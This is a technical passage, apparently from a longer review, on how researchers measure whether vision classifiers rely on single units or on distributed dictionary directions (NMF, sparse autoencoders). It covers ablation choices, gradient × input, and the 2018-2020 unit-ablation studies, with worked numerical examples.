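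Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Archetypal SAE* that NMF, SAEs and two older methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), all solve the same reconstruction problem under different constraints. K-means allows each image only one element, and PCA requires all elements to be perpendicular. Choosing a method therefore partly means choosing what a feature may look like. In their tests on four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than the two older methods at the same sparsity.

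Colin and colleagues nevertheless chose NMF for ResNet50 and VGG16. They argue that it is more stable and that it suits layers after a ReLU, where a direction with negative weights may correspond to no possible activation vector. For each unit in their study, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then paired the unit with the element that was most often the strongest on those images. This method can separate patterns that one unit mixes together, but ten elements are far fewer than the units in any layer they studied, so it can't establish whether the layer as a whole holds more patterns than units.

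### How far a direction is from a single unit

A dictionary element need not be distributed. NMF could return an element with all its weight on one unit, and the argument between the two sides would then be moot for that layer. Colin and colleagues therefore scored each element d on how close it comes to a single unit, using a measure of sparsity that Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004:

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

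Here p is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, which are all nonnegative, and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If one unit has all the weight, the two norms are equal and H = 1. If all p units have equal weight, ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂ = √p and H = 0. H averaged 0.40 over elements for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference (p-value < .001).

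These scores are easier to grasp as numbers of units. If an element has equal weights on m units and none on the others, the ratio is √m, and so

m = (√p − H(√p − 1))²

In a layer of 512 units, a score of 0.40 corresponds to about 195 units and a score of 0.45 to about 166. On this reading, the typical element in either network involves far more than one unit, and the two networks are much closer to each other than to a local code.

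But real elements don't have equal weights. Suppose an element has a weight of 1 on one unit and 0.032 on each of the other 511. It scores 0.40, the same as an element with 195 equal weights, although its cosine with that one unit's axis is 0.81. An average of 0.40 therefore rules out pure single-unit elements as the norm, but it doesn't show whether each element has a dominant unit.

The score for a given m also depends on the width of the layer. An element spread equally over 195 units scores 0.40 in a layer of 512 units but 0.71 in a layer of 2,048. ResNet50 has layers of up to 2,048 channels, while VGG16's convolutional layers have at most 512, so the two averages cover different mixtures of widths. One would have to compare layers of equal width to learn how much of the gap between 0.40 and 0.45 comes from differences in how the two networks encode patterns.

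Even a real difference in spread would not directly measure superposition, because a code can be distributed without superposition. Olah distinguishes superposition from compositional codes, in which, for example, one unit stands for green, another stands for square, and a green square activates both. Each unit has a single meaning, and the layer has no more patterns than units. An NMF element for "green square" would still put weight on both units, so it would not be axis-aligned.

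In their March 2026 preprint, Colin and colleagues wrote that ResNet50 exhibits "greater superposition" than VGG16. In the abstract of the published version, they more cautiously report lower axis-alignment, "consistent with more distributed and potentially more superposed representations". The evidence supports the second wording better.

### Would a second run find the same features?

The trained network fixes its single units, which gives them one advantage over any dictionary. A dictionary comes from a second algorithm with its own settings and random starting point. If that algorithm returns different elements on each run, a sceptic can argue that at least some of the structure comes from the algorithm rather than the classifier.

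Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 elements each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the elements of the two SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an element as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the elements were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of elements still appeared in only one.

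Many of the unshared elements were still easy to interpret, so a researcher who finds one dictionary's elements meaningful cannot assume that another run would find them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's elements as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as a complete list of the features that the model uses.

SAEs trained on vision models also vary between runs. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer, changing only the random seed. When they matched the elements of two dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was around 0.5. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur in a new run and the rest are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every element were 60 degrees from its match, so it doesn't show how many elements recur unchanged.

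Some methods are more stable than others. In Fel and colleagues' tests, the older methods, including variants of NMF, gave more consistent dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on large codes agreed more than those that keep only the K largest. But using a more stable method doesn't by itself answer the sceptic, because a method can return the same wrong answer on every run. PCA, for example, always returns perpendicular directions, even if the network's features are not perpendicular.

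Fel and colleagues' own remedy was the archetypal SAE, in which each dictionary element must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, so it can't point to a region of the space that no image reaches. With a slightly relaxed version of this rule, the dictionaries became about as stable as those from older methods and reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary SAEs did. However, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites Brzozowski and Chung, who trace this stability to how archetypal SAEs are initialized and to the metric used to score them.

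Others reply that the unstable elements matter less than one might expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each element was to reappear in a new run. The stable elements carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and individual unstable ones had little effect. They also argue that unstable elements can reflect reproducible structure and not just noise, since two runs may find the same plane in activation space but describe it with different pairs of directions.

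Li tested DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors without assigning them to classes. Li removed an element, separately removed its closest match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When Li matched the elements to SAEs whose directions had stayed random, no pairs passed.

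Dictionary size made a large difference. In one layer of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 elements and 70% with 3,072. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries agree less. This fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis, since a layer with many more patterns than units should need a large dictionary.

Pairs with similar directions could also fail. In an earlier layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching weights did. Li also tried replacing each poorly matched element with a fitted weighted sum of all the elements in the other dictionary. This succeeded for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs in any of the three main settings, which had between 544 and 2,048 such pairs each. One might expect it to work fairly often if the second run had merely divided the same plane differently.

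## How reliance is measured, and how the measure can change the answer

Li compared two dictionary elements by removing each and recording how the network's output changed. The same method can compare an element with a single unit, but the researcher first has to choose what to put in place of the removed activation, which output to record and which images to average over. Removing an element also usually changes more of the activation vector than removing a unit does, and the researcher has to decide whether to correct for that. Any of these choices can widen the gap in measured reliance between units and elements, and some can eliminate it.

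### Taking away a unit or a direction

Let a be a layer's activation vector for one image and g all the later layers, so that the logit for the class of interest is y = g(a). To ablate unit i, the researcher replaces its activation aᵢ with another value r, leaves the other units alone and recomputes the logit. The reliance score is the drop:

Δᵢ = g(a) − g(a with aᵢ = r)

Zero ablation replaces the unit's activation with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average activation over a large set of images. Resampled ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another image, chosen at random, and averages the drop over many random images.

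Suppose a unit has activation 5 on every image and a readout weight of 1. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 5, even though the unit adds the same amount for every image and so can't help tell them apart. Mean and resampled ablation both leave the logit unchanged. If the later layers are linear, the drop from mean ablation always equals the average drop from resampling. Otherwise the two can differ. Take a unit that has activation 4 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, and suppose the logit rises one for one with the activation up to an activation of 1, then stays flat. On an image where the unit is active, zero ablation lowers the logit by 1. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0.4 and lowers the logit by 0.6. Resampling sets it to 0 nine times in ten and to 4 otherwise, for an average drop of 0.9.

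To remove a dictionary element, one subtracts its code times its direction. If the dictionary rewrites the activation vector as a = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + e, where e is the part it fails to capture, then removing element i gives

a′ = a − uᵢdᵢ

In the earlier example, the element for wheels was (2, 1, 0) and the element for fur was (0, 1, 2), so an image with activations (2, 2, 2) had a code of 1 for each. Removing the wheels element leaves (0, 1, 2), which is the fur element. Ablating the middle unit instead leaves (2, 0, 2), which weakens both patterns without removing either.

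Many researchers set the code to zero and rebuild the activation vector from the remaining codes. This also discards the reconstruction error e, so part of the drop may come from the dictionary's errors. Those errors can be large. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) reports a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for NMF on the last layer of ResNet50 before the logits.

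Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used controls that separate the effect of removing an SAE element from the effect of the reconstruction itself. Sharma trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families. Sharma then zeroed one element at a time, and also ran the network on reconstructions with every element intact and on reconstructions with a randomly chosen element removed. If the intact reconstruction lowers the logit by 1 and zeroing an element lowers it by 3 in total, the element accounts for only 2 of the 3. Sharma also compared removing each element only at the position where it was most active with removing it at all 49 positions in the layer's map. A pattern that appears all over an image could easily survive removal at one position.

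### Which output, and on which images

The first version of *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin et al., 2024) measured reliance by the drop in the logit after zero ablation. But a logit can fall without putting the decision at risk, because the other logits may fall too. Suppose an image of a dog has a logit of 10 for "dog" and 7 for "wolf", and ablating a unit lowers them to 8 and 3. The margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other, rises from 3 to 5. The decision is now more secure, even though the drop in the "dog" logit suggests that the network relied on the unit to recognise the dog. Sharma therefore recorded the logit, the margin, the probability of the correct class and the share of images for which the network's answer changed.

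Researchers can also measure the drop in overall accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly before the ablation minus the share afterwards. This measure reflects only changes large enough to alter an answer, and it can hide severe damage to a single class. If the test set has 1,000 equally common classes and accuracy on one of them falls from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points. To find units that matter for particular classes, researchers have to compute the drop for each class separately.

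The choice of images matters as much. Removing one unit might lower the logit by 5 on 1% of images and have no effect on the others, while removing another lowers it by 0.5 on every image. The average drops over all images would then be 0.05 and 0.5, but over the images that activate each unit most, they could be 5 and 0.5. *Local vs distributed representations* averaged over the 300 most activating images, so its scores describe how much a unit or element matters when it is strongly active, not how often it matters.

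### Removing features one after another

Cumulative ablation removes progressively more units or elements and records the output after each removal. Fel and colleagues use a version called C-Deletion to test estimates of importance. They set the codes to zero one at a time, starting with the element ranked highest, and measure the area under the resulting output curve. A smaller area means a better ranking. C-Insertion starts with all codes at zero and restores them. C-μFidelity removes random groups of elements and measures how closely the drop in output correlates with the sum of the group's estimated scores.

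Removing features in groups can give a different answer from removing them one at a time. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and mapped how much each square lowered the score for the class. The main subject stood out on the map only when the squares were larger. The same can happen inside a layer if several units carry the same pattern.

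### Gradient × input

Ablation needs a new run of the network for every feature. Gradient × input estimates all the drops for an image at once, from the slope of the logit. For a unit and for an element, it is

unit: aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

element: uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ = uᵢ × (dᵢ₁ ∂y/∂a₁ + dᵢ₂ ∂y/∂a₂ + … + dᵢₚ ∂y/∂aₚ)

Here ∂y/∂aᵢ is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation of unit i changes slightly. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out that this treats the network roughly as a linear model.

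Ancona and colleagues derived an identity that shows when the estimate goes wrong. The drop from zero ablation equals the activation times the average slope of the logit as that activation rises from zero to its actual value, with everything else held fixed. Gradient × input instead uses the slope at the actual value, so it equals the drop if the slope is constant but can differ greatly from it otherwise.

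In a network's penultimate layer, whose activations feed directly into the logits, the slope is constant. If the codes rebuild the activations, the logit is

y = b + u₁(d₁·w) + u₂(d₂·w) + …

where dᵢ·w is the sum of the element's weights, each multiplied by the readout weight of its unit. Setting uᵢ to zero lowers the logit by uᵢ(dᵢ·w), and gradient × input gives the same number. Fel and colleagues proved that at this layer gradient × input achieves the best possible result on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity. The slope alone doesn't have this guarantee. It equals dᵢ·w on every image, including images in which the element is absent.

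The proof is of limited value because all three tests judge an estimate by ablation to zero, which at this layer is equivalent to gradient × input. For earlier layers, there is only experimental evidence. Fel and colleagues applied eight methods of estimating importance, including gradient × input, at four depths in ResNet50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, the estimates generally became more faithful towards the end of the network. This supports gradient × input more strongly in late layers than in early ones. The tests covered only the ranking of elements within one dictionary, not the ranking of an element against a unit.

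How well gradients work may also depend on the architecture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) compared ways of estimating which image patches activate an SAE element in a vision transformer. They added patches to a blank image in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the element's activation recovered. A method adapted to transformers did better than plain gradients. The test concerned what activates an element rather than what depends on it, but the doubt about gradients applies to both.

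### Four units and one element

Even in a linear network, where gradient × input is exact, the comparison between units and elements depends on how one scales the drop. If a layer has four units, each with activation 2 and readout weight 1, and b = 0, the logit is 8. One element spread evenly over the units, d = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), describes the whole activation vector with a code of 4. Removing that element subtracts (2, 2, 2, 2), while removing the first unit subtracts (2, 0, 0, 0).

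| | The element | One unit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 8 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Length of the vector removed | √16 = 4 | 2 |
| Drop divided by length | 2 | 1 |
| Drop divided by squared length | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So the network relies on the element four times as much as on a unit, or twice as much, or equally.

The undivided drop measures how much support the class loses when the whole pattern disappears. Dividing by length gives the slope of the logit along the feature's direction, which is how much the logit changes for a step of fixed size. Dividing by squared length removes the element's advantage completely. In this example, both the drop and the squared length add up over the four units, so the element's ratio is the average of the units' ratios.

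The gap grows with the number of units. If an element is spread evenly over m equally active units with equal readout weights, its drop is m times that of one unit. Divided by length, the drop is √m times as large, and divided by squared length it is the same. With m = 195, the earlier estimate for an average ResNet50 element in a layer of 512 units, the element would win by a factor of 195, by a factor of 14, or not at all. (Real elements and readout weights are uneven, so the actual ratios would differ.)

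However, a large element does not always affect the logit more than a single unit does. If the four readout weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the units' contributions cancel, so removing the element leaves the logit unchanged, while removing one unit still changes it by 2.

One argument for leaving the drop undivided is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any output. The undivided drop stays the same, but the drop divided by length halves, and the drop divided by squared length falls to a quarter. An argument against it is that it favors whichever feature takes the larger piece out of the layer. Removing all four units together also lowers the logit by 8, so the element has no advantage when the pieces compared are equal.

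### Saturation and redundancy

Later layers are rarely linear, and then the choice between ablation and gradient × input matters as well. Suppose that the later layers add up the same four activations but stop at 4:

y = min(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄, 4)

The sum is 8, well above the ceiling, so a small change in any activation has no effect on the logit. Gradient × input is therefore 0 for each unit and for the element. Removing the element lowers the logit from 4 to 0. Removing one unit leaves a sum of 6, and the logit stays at 4. Ablation shows strong reliance on the element and none on any unit, while gradient × input shows no reliance on either.

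The saturated units are also redundant, because any two of them are enough to reach the ceiling. Cumulative ablation, which removes the units one after another, produces total drops of 0, 0, 2 and then 4. A researcher who tested each unit alone and added up the results would conclude that the layer contributes nothing.

Redundancy can also make gradient × input too high. Suppose that the next layer passes on only the larger of two activations, as the max-pooling layers in many convolutional networks do, and that both units respond to fur:

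y = max(a₁, a₂), with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2.9

The logit is 3, and small changes in unit 1 change it by the same amount, so gradient × input attributes the full 3 to that unit. But ablating unit 1 lowers the logit by only 0.1, because unit 2 then determines it. For an element that covers both activations, gradient × input and ablation both give 3.

| Later layers | Ablation: one unit | Ablation: element | Gradient × input: one unit | Gradient × input: element |
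|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four units | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum with a ceiling of 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of two units (unit 1 removed) | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the element appears thirty times as important as the unit when measured by ablation to zero, but equally important when measured by gradient × input. Changing the measure can therefore erase a gap even when the network stays the same. This matters for Colin and colleagues' study because its 2024 and 2026 versions used different measures.

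Integrated gradients is a compromise between the two methods. It raises all the activations together from a baseline, usually zero, to their actual values, and multiplies each activation by the average slope of the logit with respect to it along this path. In the example with a ceiling, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each unit now receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the element receives 4. The units' scores add up to the logit. In the max-pooling example, integrated gradients still gives 3 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2, because unit 1 is larger along the whole path.

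### Activations that no image produces

Ablation can create an activation vector unlike any the network produces for a real image, and the later layers were not trained to handle such vectors. A large drop in accuracy may therefore mean that these layers lost information they needed, or only that the unusual input disrupted them.

It is hard to predict whether removing a unit or removing an element will produce less natural activations. If four units always rise and fall together, zeroing one of them can turn (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0, 2, 2, 2), which never occurs naturally. Removing their shared element changes the activations more, but the result, (0, 0, 0, 0), is how the layer responds to an ordinary image without the pattern. But subtracting an element can also push activations below zero. If two units have activations (1, 3) and one element contributes (2, 2) to the dictionary's reconstruction,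 subtracting it leaves (−1, 1), which can't occur after a ReLU. This can happen with NMF because it only approximates the activations.

Fel and colleagues measured how far reconstructed vectors were from the nearest real ones. On ResNet50, the distance score was 0.29 for both NMF and k-means and 0.36 for PCA, which can produce negative values that a ReLU never outputs. These scores are for complete reconstructions, so reconstructions with an element removed could be further from real vectors.

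Mean and resampled ablation reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. A unit that is always either 0 or 4 may average 0.4, a value it never takes. Resampling uses a value that the unit takes on some image, but that value may never occur together with the other units' current activations. Gradient × input avoids the problem because it is computed at the real activation vector. For the same reason, it gives no direct evidence of what the later layers would do if the feature were absent.

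A useful control is to remove a random direction of the same length. If this lowers the logit as much as removing the element does, the drop is probably due to disruption. Sharma's random-element control serves a similar purpose, although a random element may have a smaller code on the image than the tested element, or even a code of zero.

### Suppressing shape, texture or colour in the image

"Feature reliance" can also mean reliance on properties of the image rather than of a layer. Researchers measure it by weakening the shape, texture or colour in the images and seeing how much accuracy the classifier loses. The usual score is relative accuracy, which is the accuracy on the altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals.

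The claim that ImageNet classifiers favour texture over shape rests largely on a different method, the cue-conflict experiment. Researchers show a network pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock, and record which of the two it names. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these pictures also carries colour and bits of shape, and fills the background as well as the object. They also argue that a forced choice measures preference rather than reliance, since a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict and still classify well without it.

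Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one property at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves most edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives relative accuracy for people and for ResNet50 trained with two different recipes.

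| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The dependence also varies with the task. ResNet50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture with aerial and satellite images.

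The numbers for shape and texture are not directly comparable, for much the same reason that the drops for an element and a unit are not. Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of each alteration on a scale where an untouched image scores 1. At nearly the same setting as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left 0.52 of the texture, and it also cost the image a fifth of its shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. The network thus lost about half of the texture in one test and more than four-fifths of the shape in the other. If one divides each loss of accuracy by the share of the property removed, the basic ResNet50 scores 0.88 for local shape and 0.43 for texture. Local shape still comes out ahead, but by a factor of two instead of three and a half. (Even this is crude, because the scales for texture and shape have no common unit.)

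Suppressing a feature in the image can also produce off-distribution inputs. Shuffling pieces of an image creates hard edges between them, and these edges may confuse a network separately from the loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some pretrained networks may cope better because their training included similar alterations.

Shuffling images and measuring the drop in accuracy can show that a classifier uses a kind of visual information, but not which units carry it. One network might detect ears with a single unit and another with a direction over 50 units, and shuffling could lower their accuracy by the same amount. Even if a classifier relies heavily on local shape, removing a unit that responds to local shape may do little harm, because other units may carry the same information.

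To connect the image level with the element level, one has to intervene at both. Sharma blurred the image patch where an SAE element was most active to test whether the classifier needed that patch, and in separate runs zeroed the element to test whether the classifier needed it. If blurring lowers the logit but zeroing does not, the classifier probably uses the patch through other elements. This is consistent with Sharma's overall finding that the information behind a prediction was often spread over several elements and several parts of the image.

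### Does "relies more" have an answer?

A sceptic can conclude from these examples that "the network relies more on A than on B" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the intervention and the normalisation. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the point with an investor whose capital after ten years will be C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. An extra euro adds 1.05 euros to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and 10 euros if it goes into the second. But if the investor has put 1,000 euros in the first and 10 in the second, the first will provide 1,050 euros and the second only 100. Even when the investor's finances are fully known, which investment matters more depends on whether we measure the effect of an extra euro or the total each investment provides.

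The best reply is that a study's purpose can determine which measure to use. To find out what a decision would lose without a pattern, a researcher should replace the pattern with what the layer produces when the pattern is absent, and report the drop without dividing it. Cumulative ablation is the better choice for finding the shortest accurate account of a decision, with the comparison based on how many units and how many elements it takes to restore the logit. On this view, "relies more" could stand for several different questions, each of which has a definite answer.

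General principles can also rule out some measures. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, treats completeness as desirable, meaning that the scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. Ablating one unit at a time violates completeness in the max-pooling example, where the drops of 0.1 and 0 add up to 0.1 rather than 3. But completeness allows different ways to divide the total between the two units. Integrated gradients gives them 3 and 0, while removing both units in each order and averaging their drops gives 1.55 and 1.45. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* shows that fourteen methods, including gradient × input and ablation, differ in how they divide such joint effects between features.

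The reply succeeds against the broadest form of scepticism, but the comparison between units and elements is still unusually sensitive to how the drop is scaled. In the linear four-unit example, zero ablation, gradient × input and integrated gradients all give 8 and 2, yet the ratio is four, two or one depending on the divisor. The undivided drop tends to favour features that occupy many units, so a claim that classifiers rely more on distributed features is much stronger if it also holds when the drop is divided by length.

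## What happens when single units are removed

Before researchers compared units with dictionary elements, they studied the simpler question of how much worse a classifier gets when it loses a unit. In 2018 two groups ran nearly the same experiment and drew opposite conclusions about whether individual units are worth studying. Both set activations to zero and recorded the loss of performance, without dividing it by the magnitude of the activations they removed. Their results are therefore good for comparing one unit with another, but not for comparing a unit with a direction spread over two hundred units.

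### Memorising networks need more of their units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked why some networks do well on new images while others do well only on the images they trained on. A large network can memorise a training set even if the labels are nonsense. To produce networks that had to memorise, the researchers shuffled the labels of some fraction of the training images, so that no visible pattern linked those images to their labels. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet.

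They then removed units one at a time in random order and plotted accuracy against the number removed. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on random labels can't predict the labels of new images better than chance. Every curve started near 100% and ended at chance. Accuracy fell sooner in networks trained on corrupted labels than in those trained on true labels, although more corruption did not always mean an earlier fall.

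The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, because the network has to store something about each image instead of using one real pattern for thousands of them. A unit picked at random is therefore more likely to carry something the network uses. The researchers also added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs a layer along random directions instead of along its axes, and the performance of the memorising networks again fell more. So this part of the study doesn't favour either single units or distributed features.

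The link with generalisation also held when all the labels were true. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, image order and learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks, trained with 96 different settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used this area to pick the best of 48 settings, they got one of the top five 83% of the time, but the very best only 13% of the time.

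Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, made networks less dependent on individual units only up to the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, MNIST networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels. A memorising network can withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has learned, but it loses this protection once all the copies are removed. Batch normalisation had a more general effect, although it was not designed for this purpose. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to the removal of units.

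### Selective units did not matter more

The second half of the study concerned which units matter. Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

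If a network relies mainly on class-selective units to classify images, removing them should do the most damage. The researchers removed units one at a time and recorded how much the loss, the error measure that training minimises, rose on test images. In the MNIST network, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of that correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

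Batch normalisation made networks more robust and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying such units to explain networks may mislead researchers.

They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for visual features. The difference is large. A unit that detects snow would respond to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity would be modest however well it detected snow. The result also doesn't mean that all units matter equally. Earlier work on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting parts of them, had found that the summed size of a filter's weights predicts how much its removal hurts. In the ImageNet network this sum was unrelated to selectivity. (*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests whether large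 weights are a reliable sign of importance. It ranks all of a network's weights by size, divides the ranking into intervals and measures how much of the accuracy each interval accounts for.)

### The same test, one class at a time

Later in 2018, several *Network Dissection* researchers replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing a unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured the change for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, which has 365 scene classes.

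In AlexNet trained on Places, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. The 365 classes are equally common in the test set, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A 0.2-point drop in that average means the class accuracies fell by a net total of about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them.

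Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed individually, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing the five units that mattered most to a given class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

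These figures need a control because the researchers reported the worst-hit of 365 classes for each unit. With 200 test images per class, one image changes a class's accuracy by half a point, so the largest drop among 365 noisy changes will look like damage even if the unit does nothing. The researchers rotated the layer's axes at random, as in *Network Dissection*, and removed the rotated directions one at a time. This hurt the worst-hit classes less than removing real units did, so chance alone can't explain the damage. In this layer, units matter more to particular classes than random directions do, but the gap in overall accuracy was so small that the researchers had to magnify it a thousandfold to make it visible.

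A random direction is a weak baseline because it mixes every unit in the layer in arbitrary proportions, whereas a dictionary element combines units that tend to be active together. The control shows that removing a single unit does more damage than removing a random direction, but it doesn't show whether removing a well-chosen direction would do more damage than either.

The researchers then looked for properties that predict the damage.

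| Property of the unit | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | more selective units did less damage | strong predictor of more damage |
| Correlation with the predicted probability of a class | more correlated units did less damage | strong predictor of more damage |
| Match with a labelled visual concept | better-matched units did less damage | weaker predictor of more damage |
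| Summed size of the weights | predicted more damage | predicted more damage |

Selectivity thus predicted opposite results depending on which accuracy the researchers measured. They thought a unit's match with visual concepts was a weaker predictor because units that detect a concept contribute to many classes.

They could also predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. They fitted a simple classifier to the unit properties of three AlexNets and tested it on two others trained from different random weights. Its prediction was correct for 38% to 39% of the units, far more often than guessing among 365 classes would be.

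The training method affected how much the damage from removing units was concentrated in a few classes. Batch normalisation reduced the accuracy losses of the worst-hit classes, which fits Morcos and colleagues' finding that it lowers selectivity. Dropping out half of the channels in the last convolutional layer during training reduced these losses much further, but it also left far fewer units that matched a visual concept and lowered overall accuracy by 2 points. In the layer below, single units became more important to particular classes.

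### Twenty units for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended the per-class approach in 2020, using a VGG16 trained on the 365 scene classes. The researchers tested the network on a balanced two-way task, such as telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance accuracy is 50%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for the class on training images. They then measured the drop in accuracy on different images, so that a unit could not appear important just because of luck in the ranking.

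The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network was 31.4 points better than chance at recognising ski resorts. Removing four units eliminated more than half of that advantage, and removing 20 eliminated about nine-tenths. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 preserved nearly nine-tenths of it. Results were similar when averaged over all 365 classes: removing the 20 most important units left an accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

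This is strong evidence that a class can depend on a small part of a layer. But the code is not local, because classes share units. Choosing the 20 most important units for each of the 365 classes makes 7,300 selections from only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. This resembles the sparse distributed code in the earlier dog and wolf example, in which each object used a few units and shared some of them.

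The researchers also found that the units that best matched visual concepts were important to many classes, while units important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. A grandmother cell for ski resorts, by contrast, would be easy to interpret and important only to that class.

### Why both results hold

Most of the disagreement comes from averaging, which can hide severe damage to a single class. If removing a unit reduced accuracy on one of 365 equally common classes from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. If removing an unselective unit reduced accuracy on every class by one point, overall accuracy would fall by 1 point, nearly four times as much. The more selective a unit is, the less its removal can change overall accuracy, so this measure is bound to understate the importance of selective units.

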